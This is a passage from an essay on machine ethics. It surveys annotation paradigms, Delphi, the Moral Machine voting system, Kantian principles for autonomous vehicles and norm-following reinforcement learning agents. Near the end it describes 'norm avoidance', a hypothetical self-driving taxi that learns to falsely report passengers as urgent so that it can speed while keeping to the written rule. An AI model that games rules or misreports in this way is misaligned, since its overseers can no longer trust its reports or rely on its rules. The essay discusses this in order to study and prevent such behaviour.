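*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for a different distinction, between two kinds of instruction that a researcher can give to annotators, the people who label data. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own opinions, so that the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to put their opinions aside and apply one view, set out in the researcher's guidelines. A social media company that wants a program to enforce its content policy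 needs prescriptive annotation.

To test the contrast, they had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal feelings and 0.78 in the group that used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was 0.15. So a question about whether something meets a rule can still collect personal opinions if the rule is too vague to apply.

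| Question | Term used by Röttger and colleagues | Term used by Balagopalan and colleagues | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive | The annotator's own judgement |
| Does this post meet the criteria in these guidelines? | Prescriptive | Descriptive | How the annotator applies someone else's definition |
| Does this dog break the pet code? | Presumably prescriptive | Normative | How the annotator applies someone else's rule |

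Balagopalan and colleagues class the question about guidelines as descriptive because it is about whether a post has certain features, even if people see those features differently. It is still close to a normative question, since a company that asks whether a post meets its definition of hate speech usually intends to remove the post if it does. None of the three questions is about whether the definition or the rule is good.

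Guidelines at least make the adopted standard visible. As Röttger and colleagues point out, people can read them and object to the view they contain. Guidelines also make disagreement between annotators easier to interpret, because it indicates that somebody misapplied them or that they were inadequate. If annotators give their own views instead, disagreement might come from a mistake or a real difference of opinion, and the labels don't show which.

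But even a dataset with good guidelines usually doesn't record which guideline led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record both the label for each item and the guidelines that apply to it. A company that later drops a guideline could then find the labels that depended on it.

### Delphi

Annotators who follow guidelines apply somebody else's standard. A more ambitious idea is to collect people's own moral judgements and use them to teach a program what is right and wrong in general. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021.

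*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model that returned a short verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". Killing a bear to save a child was okay, but killing one to please a child was wrong. Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On examples that the researchers had held back from training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. The figure for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, was 79.5 per cent without any examples to learn from.

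Members of the public got stranger verdicts from Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it said it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better verdicts would not have solved the problem. They first object to the data. Delphi called it bad for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It answered "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first is presumably a matter of religious teaching and the second of health. A program that treats all of these as moral judgements loses information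 about what people meant.

Talat and colleagues' main objection is that Delphi uses the data to do normative ethics, though its creators had called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. They argue that a moral judgement ranks some actions or states of the world above others, so a machine that issues such judgements is doing normative ethics. They point out that a survey researcher expects people to disagree and reports the disagreement. But Delphi has to return one verdict, and it cannot follow two conflicting judgements.

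Their claim that providing an ethical judgement is normative regardless of context goes a little too far. Delphi's answer "It's wrong" leaves out whose opinion it is, so it can be mistaken for advice. If Delphi had answered that 80 per cent of a group of American crowdworkers would call the action wrong, it would have been reporting opinions, like Searle's anthropologist, and nobody could have mistaken this for advice.

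Labelling the output properly would not be enough if developers then used it to decide what a machine should do. Jiang and colleagues did this in one experiment, where a program wrote several possible next sentences for a story and Delphi picked the most morally positive one. Delphi's predictions of what crowdworkers would say thus served as the standard for what the program should write. Human raters judged the resulting stories more caring and fair than those from the other methods the researchers tried.

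### The reply to the critics

Jiang and colleagues answer this kind of criticism in general terms in their 2025 article. They say that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how to live. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that rules such as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" conflict in ordinary cases and that abstract rules are hard for machines to apply. They add that researchers' own values have less influence on the result if they instead collect many people's views about simple situations, but accept that some influence is unavoidable.

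Jiang and colleagues cite John Rawls for philosophical support, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could study many people's judgements about particular cases and work out the principles behind them. His proposal was more selective than crowdsourcing, because he set conditions for who counted as a competent judge and which of their judgements counted as considered. Jiang and colleagues note that he later added constraints from principles of justice, so that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They acknowledge that Delphi itself starts only from people's judgements.

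To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, most often when the statement concerned people of low social or economic status. The researchers counted every contradiction as bias because they assumed that everyone should have every right in the declaration. They adopted this norm themselves, rather than taking it from the Norm Bank, and used it to judge what Delphi had learned from the crowd.

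When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. They take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The ambiguity of the first wording may partly explain the drop. "People from North Korea have the right to" do something can be a claim about human rights or about what their government allows, and on the second reading Delphi might have been correct to disagree.

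The researchers then tried to correct Delphi by collecting more crowdsourced judgements on questions it had got wrong, which reduced disagreement with the original statements to 0.7 per cent. They also made a separate version that combined Delphi with ten written moral rules. It did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged questions designed to trip it up, and 2.0 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank score does not establish that its moral judgements were worse, because where the rules led it to disagree with the crowd, either might have been right.

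### Putting moral dilemmas to a vote

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors pairs of unavoidable accidents involving a self-driving car and asks which outcome they prefer. For example, the car might either hit a barrier and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians. The site's founders wanted to learn how people make such choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, realised that a system could also use the answers to make such choices automatically. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

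Their system works in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, which the system describes by features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. The system uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature.
3. It combines these individual models into one model of the whole society, by averaging the weights.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the combined model to work out how people would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to choose one.

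The car would use the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do. So even in this system, an adopted norm takes priority over people's reported preferences.

Choosing a voting rule is normally a serious problem, because different rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Plurality voting counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their system. In their combined model, each outcome has a typical value plus random variation of the same size for every outcome. If outcome A has a higher typical value than outcome B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The outcome with the highest typical value is therefore a winner under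 every common voting rule.

The result is elegant, but the voting rules agree because of the third step. Before the vote, that step combines the differing views of more than a million people into a single imaginary person whose opinion varies at random. A group's firm, unusual views are therefore averaged with everyone else's.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this does to minorities. They imagine a majority and a minority, each with one set of weights that all its members share. A set of weights is an arrow in space, and the angle between two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes, and at 150 degrees about five-sixths. Averaging produces a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is

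(angle between the majority's arrow and the average) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the less influence it has. Suppose the minority makes up a quarter of the population. If the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the average lies about 18.4 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority gets its way in about 20 per cent of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, its share falls to about 9 per cent.

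A majority vote on each dilemma would be worse for this minority, which would lose every time. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with a proportional share of decisions, but a shortfall from that share is a fault only if proportional shares are fair, which has to be argued separately. Under averaging, people can also gain by misreporting their views. If both groups exaggerate, there may be no stable outcome, and whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would remove the reason to exaggerate, but few people would want a car to make life-and-death decisions by lottery.

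### Whether the most popular option is right

Kim and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind the voting system as an argument:

1. People collectively gave the most points to saving the passenger.
2. The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
3. Therefore saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

The argument is valid, but Kim and colleagues call its second statement, a bridge premise, questionable. Their counterexample is Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837, where delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. They suggest "Opinions about a Machine" as a more accurate name for the website. They still count the system as a hybrid design because it aims to maximise overall utility, which they regard as an intrinsic value.

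There are arguments for the premise. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that philosophers have debated the correct ethical principles for centuries without agreeing. A car in an emergency has to act before they agree, and if the public does not decide what it should do, its manufacturer will. They also quote a suggestion by other researchers that combining many people's moral views could produce a better system than any individual's, because idiosyncratic mistakes would cancel out.

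If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be correct about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and even more often in a larger crowd. Talat and colleagues recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Somebody could check that guess by weighing the ox, but moral verdicts have no comparable check, so we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters' mistakes are independent or shared. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe.

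A democrat can defend voting without claiming that the majority is usually right. People who share the roads share the risks, and they disagree about how cars should distribute those risks. None has a special right to impose an answer on the others. They should therefore use a procedure that gives everyone an equal say and accept its result as binding even when they think it mistaken, as people do with elections. On this view, the bridge premise is that machines ought to follow decisions reached by a fair procedure, which doesn't imply that those decisions are morally correct.

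This premise is much better. It can also deal with much of the Pennsylvania example, since the black men who stood to lose the vote had nothing like an equal say at the convention. But they were a small minority and might have lost an equal vote too. Most democracies protect some rights from ordinary majorities for this reason. A system built on this defence would need similar protections, and its designers would have to adopt them before counting any votes.

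Moral Machine does not meet the conditions of the defence. Its visitors chose to take part, so they are not a fair sample of the people whom self-driving cars might hit. They said which of two outcomes they preferred on a website for studying human decisions, and were not deciding how real cars should behave. They had no chance to hear each other's arguments first or to repeal the result later. Talat and colleagues say that systems that derive norms from existing judgements amount to "populism without democracy". They think that debate is essential to ethics because societies change their minds through it, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts. The crowdworkers whose judgements were used to train Delphi did not make its new judgements and cannot correct them.

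A better procedure could avoid some of these faults. Feffer and colleagues recommend deliberation among the people affected instead of settling their disagreements with a formula. A legislature could study the Moral Machine data, debate them and pass a law about how cars should behave in accidents. That law would be an adopted norm, and citizens would know whom to vote out if they disliked it. The 18 million comparisons would still be evidence about people's opinions, which the legislators could follow or ignore.

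### When people think that common behaviour is right

Collecting people's judgements instead of their behaviour is supposed to prevent a machine from treating whatever people do as acceptable. This will not fully succeed if people judge actions partly by how common they are. *The Moral Choice Machine* cites a 2018 suggestion by Lindström and colleagues that what people perceive as common largely determines moral norms. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe similarly argued in 2017 that people's idea of what is normal blends what they think is average with what they think is ideal.

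More recent evidence supports this. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, an international study, includes ratings of 150 behaviours in particular situations. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they rated it. The correlation was very strong, at 0.84, but it doesn't show that believing a behaviour is common causes people to consider it appropriate. People also tend to do what they consider appropriate, which would make appropriate behaviour common.

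An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing only how common an act appears. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants rated hypothetical acts as more acceptable when more individuals performed them. The effect was clearest for acts that were neither good nor bad, and in the main experiment it was statistically significant only for those. Seeing many people do something may therefore influence judgements mainly where people have no firm opinion already. That could easily be true of a rolling stop at an empty junction, but not of killing a pedestrian.

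It is less clear why people would reason like this. *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing?* offers an evolutionary hypothesis. Being on the minority side of a dispute could once have led to punishment, expulsion or death, so people may have evolved to use others' public behaviour as a guide to what is moral.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 drivers who approve of rolling through the stop sign approve only because nearly everyone else does it. The town then installs a camera, and most drivers begin stopping. In new interviews, those 100 drivers change their minds, and support for a full stop rises from 700 to 800. A program trained on the interviews would become more confident that cars should stop, although the junction is no more dangerous. It would have learned about the camera's effect on traffic through people's opinions.

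A program like Delphi could also have this influence. If many people consulted it and its verdicts made an opinion seem more widespread than it was, some might adopt that opinion, and the next round of crowdsourcing would record it. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned how many people perform an act, not how many approve of it. But it fits Talat and colleagues' claim that a model that produces moral judgements also reinforces norms.

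Trying to remove every trace of common behaviour from people's judgements would be a mistake, because whether an action is right sometimes depends on what others do, as when pedestrians keep to one side of a corridor. A driver might also approve of rolling through a stop sign because stopping where nobody else does could cause a rear-end collision. This safety reason would matter even to someone who doesn't care about fitting in.

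People can also judge actions without relying on how common they are now. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, found that adults and children facing new situations favour rules that would have better consequences if everyone hypothetically followed them. This may explain why many people feel obliged to vote or recycle even when others don't. An interviewer at the stop sign could ask drivers whether rolling through would be acceptable if hardly anyone did it, and what would happen if everyone did. Drivers who approve only because the habit is common should say no to the first question. Those worried about rear-end collisions might also say no, so the interviewer would need to ask drivers for their reasons too.

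## Can written principles judge what a system has learned from behaviour?

Kim and colleagues base their hybrid design on factual questions whose answers may affect what is right, such as what would happen if every driver rolled through the stop sign. Designers choose ethical principles and defend them by argument, and the principles determine which facts matter. Learning from behaviour "does none of the normative work", because data about people only establish those facts.

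### From a plan to a factual question

Kim and colleagues apply their principles to action plans. An action plan consists of an action and the reasons that someone thinks justify it, such as "if the junction is empty and I am in a hurry, I will roll through". They write it as

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where C(a) stands for the reasons that apply to agent *a*, and A(a) for the action. The arrow means that *a* regards the reasons as justifying the action, not that the action follows logically from them. If a self-driving vehicle carries out the plan, the agent is whoever designed its software.

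The reasons matter because Kim and colleagues draw on the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. They argue that someone who thinks certain reasons justify her action must, to be consistent, accept that they would justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply. This leads to their generalization principle:

◇ₐ P( ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ∀x means "for every agent *x*", ∧ means "and", P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, the agent can rationally believe that everyone could adopt her plan while her own reasons still applied and she still acted on them.

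A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it.

Putting a plan into the formula produces a test proposition, a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be permissible. For the theft, the claim is that people could still get away with stealing if everyone in the shoplifter's position stole. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react.

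### The ambulance siren

Suppose a designer programs a self-driving ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever doing so would save time. C(a) is that the siren would save time, and A(a) is using it. The test proposition is that the designer can rationally believe sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip, including trips back to the depot. If most drivers would ignore sirens that sounded this often, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

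Suppose ambulances in her town use sirens on 20 per cent of trips, all of them emergencies, and a siren saves four minutes on average. A program trained on the town's records might correctly predict that a siren would save four minutes on the next trip. But to judge the test proposition, she would need evidence about a town where sirens sound on every trip, which the records do not cover.

She therefore looks at other towns. Where ambulances use sirens on half their trips, a siren saves 2.5 minutes, and where they use them on 80 per cent, it saves one minute. If the saving keeps falling at this rate, it reaches zero when every trip has a siren. Her reason for using the siren would then no longer apply, so the plan fails.

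She could add the condition that the patient needs urgent care. The new plan passes, because if every ambulance followed it, sirens would still sound on only 20 per cent of trips and would still save four minutes.

In a town where crews used sirens to get home for lunch, an imitation learner would learn to do the same. The hybrid design could use the crews' habit only as evidence of how other drivers respond to sirens.

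### Local custom as a fact

Local custom can still affect what a principle permits. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who wants to join a main road without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. In others, they consider it wrong and do not expect it, so it could cause a crash. The principle that drivers should choose the action with the best expected consequences can therefore permit the manoeuvre in one place and forbid it in another.

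Designers could survey drivers about which manoeuvres are acceptable and use their answers to predict what other drivers will expect. Kim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people expect machines to follow different norms than humans. A self-driving car might therefore have to wait where a human driver could pull out.

A car that imitated local drivers would often behave like one built on the hybrid design. The two would differ if a common custom was harmful. Suppose drivers in one town usually push into traffic, and collision records show that drivers there who wait for a gap have half as many crashes. The imitator would keep pushing in, while the designers of the hybrid car would have a reason to make it wait. They would need records from the same town, because waiting might be more dangerous where nobody expects it.

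### Utility and autonomy

The merging example relies on the utility principle, which says an agent must be able to rationally believe that no other available ethical action would produce more total expected utility for everyone affected. Kim and colleagues define utility as what the agent is rationally committed to valuing for its own sake, such as happiness, regardless of what people in general happen to value. The agent compares only actions that pass the other two principles, so a large benefit could not justify a theft.

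The third principle is respect for autonomy. An agent should not adopt a plan if she is rationally required to believe that it conflicts with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans do not conflict if she can rationally believe either that both actions are possible together or that the reasons for them cannot both apply.

For example, a man starts crossing the road to catch a bus, and a passer-by sees a car he has missed and pulls him back. She uses force but does not violate his autonomy, because he planned to cross only if the road was clear. Interfering with an unethical plan is not a violation either, so the principle allows self-defence.

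In a harder case, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the driver brakes, the car behind may hit hers. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake. She can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely, but she cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian's plans are compatible with being hit.

### What the principles leave open

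The verdict in the braking example depends heavily on what someone "can rationally believe". A small chance that the car behind will stop is enough to make braking permissible. The pedestrian might also have a small chance of jumping clear, but Kim and colleagues do not count this in favour of driving on. They may be right that braking is permissible, but they need a standard for when someone can rationally believe in a remote possibility.

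That standard is a norm about belief, and it does not come from traffic records. Two engineers could agree about all the footage and still disagree about what the driver may rationally believe. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a threshold, such as ignoring possibilities less likely than one in a thousand. But the threshold would be a normative input in the part of the design that is supposed to deal only with facts.

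The principles are also only necessary conditions for an action to be ethical. Kim and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, so a plan could pass all three tests and still be wrong. When only one option passes, as in the braking example, it may be the best available, but the tests are less decisive when several pass.

At the stop sign, the plan might be "if the junction looks empty and rolling would save time, I will roll through". This plan probably passes the generalization test, since 900 of the 1,000 drivers already roll through and presumably still save time. It may also respect autonomy, since a slow roll through an apparently empty junction need not conflict with anyone's plans. If it passes both tests, the verdict depends on utility. Ten million rolling stops might save three seconds each, about 8,300 hours in total, and cause five extra injuries. Traffic data could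 establish these figures but not whether the time saved is worth the injuries. The three principles also don't mention the traffic code, so a designer who wanted the car to obey it for its own sake would have to add a principle.

The result can also depend on how someone describes the plan. Adding the patient's urgent need to the ambulance plan rightly changed the verdict. But a shoplifter might claim that his plan applies only to blue watches on Tuesdays, since shops might not bother to prevent such rare thefts. Kim and colleagues therefore require the plan to state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. The shoplifter would presumably steal a red watch on Wednesday too, so the colour and the day are not among his reasons.

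This safeguard works only if someone knows what the agent's reasons are. A designer can state her reasons for writing a rule, but a neural network that has learned when to sound a siren comes with no such statement. Several sets of reasons might fit its behaviour equally well, just as several combinations of rewards and planners fitted the driver's behaviour at the stop sign, so an engineer who chose one set would be testing her own interpretation of the network.

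For this reason, Kim and colleagues accept that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based. They think this is practical because engineers already maintain large rule-based programs. An ordinary car, for example, runs on more than 100,000 lines of code. Engineers can apply the tests to the machine's rules beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to run them itself.

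They also suggest deriving rules that approximate the behaviour of a machine-learning system and testing those rules instead. This would extend the method to systems that are not rule-based, but the results would be less reliable. If the rules matched a network's decisions in 99 per cent of situations, the tests would not show whether its decisions in the other 1 per cent were ethical.

### Limits on a learner

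An earlier proposal, by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), leaves more to the learner. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* criticised researchers for turning to inverse reinforcement learning to guarantee ethical AI. It argued that people and machines need explicitly represented norms to manage basic social coordination and reason morally with one another. As Kim and colleagues describe the proposal, designers would use written ethical rules to constrain what a machine learns from observation.

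Kim and colleagues largely agree, but ask what the machine can still learn within those constraints. If it learns ethical norms from people's behaviour, the gap between "is" and "ought" reappears. A machine that learns only facts still needs a further principle to decide what to do.

Suppose a designer adds a rule that a car trained on the 1,000 drivers must always stop fully at stop signs. The car stops, although it still infers that drivers prefer to roll through them. But if most of the drivers also pass cyclists with only half a metre to spare, and the designer has no rule about cyclists, the car will learn to pass them that closely too.

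The car's designer might reasonably let it learn some things from recordings, such as how gently passengers like it to brake. The bridge premise "brake in the way passengers find comfortable" is easy to defend when the road is clear. But the car also learns how to pass cyclists from the same recordings, and the designer may not realise that this needs a rule.

### Learning a rule from demonstrations

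In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues tried to have a program learn the constraint itself from examples. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which a character eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating a special capsule lets him eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each. The researchers wanted the program to learn not to eat ghosts, but did not give it this rule directly.

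Their system has three parts:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from 100 demonstrations in which the player tries to avoid eating ghosts. The program then learns a constrained policy that maximises this reward.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a second policy, which maximises points in the original game.
3. An orchestrator learns which policy to use at each moment. A setting called λ determines how much weight it gives to the constraint reward relative to points, from 0 for points alone to 1 for the constraint reward alone.

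Pac-Man scored an average of about 1,676 per game under the points policy. Under the constrained policy he scored about 1,269 and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game. When the two policies were combined, the number of ghosts he ate fell abruptly as λ rose, from many at 0.215 or below to almost none above 0.22. At moderate settings, the orchestrator used the constrained policy when Pac-Man could eat a ghost and the points policy otherwise.

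The researchers kept the policies separate mainly so that an observer can see which one is controlling Pac-Man at any moment. But someone still has to choose λ, and a small change in it could make the system stop following the norm. So although the norm comes from the demonstrations, choosing λ is also a judgment about what the system ought to do.

The demonstrations came from another program, which the researchers had trained with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost. They also made it move at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The norm therefore began as a written penalty, and the main system had to recover it from behaviour.

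The system recovered the rule against eating ghosts, but not how serious a violation was. In the reward used to train the demonstrator, eating a ghost was at most twice as bad as losing the game, which carried a 500-point penalty. In the inferred reward, it was about four times as bad as losing. This made little difference in the experiment, but it could matter if Pac-Man had to eat a ghost to avoid losing. With human demonstrators, researchers would have no written penalty to compare with the inferred one.

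Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the constraint reward mixes moral penalties with ordinary game scoring, since it also rewards Pac-Man for eating dots and winning, and penalises him for losing. They argue that this leaves no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral or immoral.

The reward inferred for Pac-Man is a sum of four features, so an observer could separate the penalty for eating ghosts from the rest, but only because the researchers had made the number of ghosts eaten one of those features. If people demonstrated good driving, an observer might not know whether they slowed down near a school to protect children or to avoid a fine.

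Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a separate reward function for morality. They find a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues more promising because it gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values by importance. But the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

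Separating moral rewards from other rewards does not make them correct, either. Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an earlier example by Abel and colleagues, in which a machine has no information about which is ethical, baking people a cake or killing them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and follow the answer. In one version of the machine's world, killing three people earns three points. The example may be a joke, but it shows how a machine could produce a terrible result by following a clearly separate moral standard.

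### Supervisors with written norms

Designers can instead write the norms down and place a supervisor over the learner. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a supervisor that gives a trained agent the ethical requirements that apply in a given situation. They wrote the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which exceptions can override general rules.

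A supervisor for the stop sign might use these invented norms:

1. A car must not pass a stop sign without halting.
2. If a police officer waves the car on, it may pass without halting.
3. If the car has wrongly entered the junction without halting, it must clear the junction as soon as it safely can.

The supervisor receives facts about the situation, such as whether a police officer is present. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules, then derives which actions the norms allow. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld and colleagues put the prover inside the agent's control loop, so that the agent could comply with norms while still using its learned behaviour. If the law no longer required a full stop, designers could edit the first norm without retraining the car.

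The third norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once someone has violated another obligation. According to AIhub, such norms can cause problems for many basic methods of safe reinforcement learning. For example, a method that only prevents violations offers no guidance after one has happened. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead trains agents to minimise penalties for violations, and demonstrates the method in case studies involving contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and time-dependent obligations.

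Researchers have also used the supervisor during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the agent played "Vegan Pac-Man", the version in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. When the researchers replaced this ban with a more complex set of norms requiring him to be benevolent, the agent behaved in the same way. An observer would therefore need access to the supervisor to tell which norms Pac-Man was following.

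A supervisor can still apply a good norm to the wrong facts. If a camera fails to recognise a police officer, the car will stop when it should go. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that a supervisor that relied on people's answers about facts might also enforce a rule more strictly than its writers intended.

The agents in the Pac-Man experiments learned from game scores, so these results do not show how well a supervisor would control a system trained on human behaviour. The supervisor would also have the same weakness as Arnold and colleagues' proposal, because it would leave the learner in control of anything the written norms did not cover.

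### Norms from a children's comic

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used stories to teach a machine norms. The stories came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not. Earlier research had trained a language model to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative, meaning in line with a society's expectations, or non-normative. The model was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic, and 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text.

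Al Nahian and colleagues used this classifier as a normative prior, a general tendency towards acceptable behaviour that an agent brings to a new task. They tested it in three text-based worlds:

- In Playground World, a child prepares for a team game and can help or annoy teammates along the way. None of these extra actions is necessary.
- In Superhero World, the agent must stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender.
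- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the chance of some rewards by helping people.

One agent received only the task reward. Two others received the task reward multiplied by a score from the classifier. A fourth kept the task reward but used the classifier to re-rank the available actions at each step, a method called policy shaping.

In Superhero World, the task-only agent favoured the violent route, while the two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one. In Clerk World, the agents with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped anyone, perhaps partly because multiplying a task reward of zero still gives zero, even when the action is kind. The agent with policy shaping helped much more often, but its task score was only about 40 per cent of the highest observed.

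The classifier was also sensitive to wording. To keep their own wording from influencing the results, the researchers asked 50 people to write descriptions of the actions, and used three descriptions of each. With two of the three sets of descriptions, one agent strongly preferred the normative route in Superhero World. With the third, it mixed normative and non-normative actions, although the actions had not changed.

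Some of the classifier's average scores were strange. For the act of annoying teammates, its confidence was 0.345 that the action was normative and 0.218 that it was not. For walking south, the scores were 0.279 and 0.365. An agent that relied on these scores would have more reason to avoid walking south than annoying its teammates.

Al Nahian and colleagues call their approach a form of descriptive ethics, limited to the people who hold the norms. But the comic's creators used Gallant to show children how they should behave, not to record how children do behave, so the labels express the creators' standard. The classifier learned this standard from examples, without a written rule that someone could inspect or correct.

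Using the comic at least separates the source of the norm from the task data, and the researchers could replace it with stories from another society. They warn that the comic reflects Western norms and that norms can change.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes π-NoCCHIO, a system that combines written norms with learned exceptions. It is named after the wooden puppet whose companion, Jiminy Cricket, acts as his conscience. A reinforcement learning agent takes the role of Pinocchio, and a group of advisors takes the role of Jiminy by presenting the arguments of different stakeholders, such as a car's user, its manufacturer and the police.

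The norms, such as a ban on speeding, must be explicit. The advisors' arguments determine whether a norm applies in a given situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can restore it by defeating the first. In an invented example, the fact that a driver is carrying a patient who needs urgent care might defeat the ban on speeding, but an icy road might defeat that argument and restore the ban.

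Writing down every exception would be laborious, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm to extract the arguments behind the advisors' decisions. This could make common behaviour a standard again. If police officers never stop drivers who roll through a junction at walking pace, an algorithm that learned from the officers' decisions might infer an exception that the traffic code does not contain. A legislator could read the exception and reject it, but would have to know that it came from the officers' habits, not the law.

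The systems differ in where their norms come from and in how someone could change them.

| System | Source of the norm | Written or learned? | How someone could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' hybrid design | Designers' ethical arguments | Written | Adopt a different principle |
| Policy orchestration | Researchers' penalty, shown through demonstrations | Learned | Provide new demonstrations |
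| Normative supervisor | Norms that designers enter | Written | Edit the norms |
| Normative prior | Creators of a children's comic | Learned | Train the classifier on other stories |
| π-NoCCHIO | Stakeholders | Norms written, reasons for exceptions extracted by an algorithm | Edit the norms or the exceptions |

Written norms are easier to change, but a learner may find ways around them. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. An agent might bring about the circumstances that count as an exception. A self-driving taxi that is allowed to speed when carrying an urgent patient could learn to look for passengers with minor injuries and report them as urgent, which would let it speed while complying with the written norm.

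Alcaraz proposes ways to make reinforcement learning agents less likely to do this. Kim and colleagues' generalization principle offers a way to judge the taxi's behaviour. The taxi's plan would be "if reporting a passenger as urgent would let me speed, I will do so". If every taxi followed it, the authorities would soon stop accepting such reports, just as shops would install security if everyone stole watches. The plan therefore fails the principle's test. But the taxi learned by trial and error and never stated a plan, so someone would have to notice the pattern in its trips and put the plan into words before they could apply the principle.

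## Can a system store how common an act is apart from whether it is allowed?

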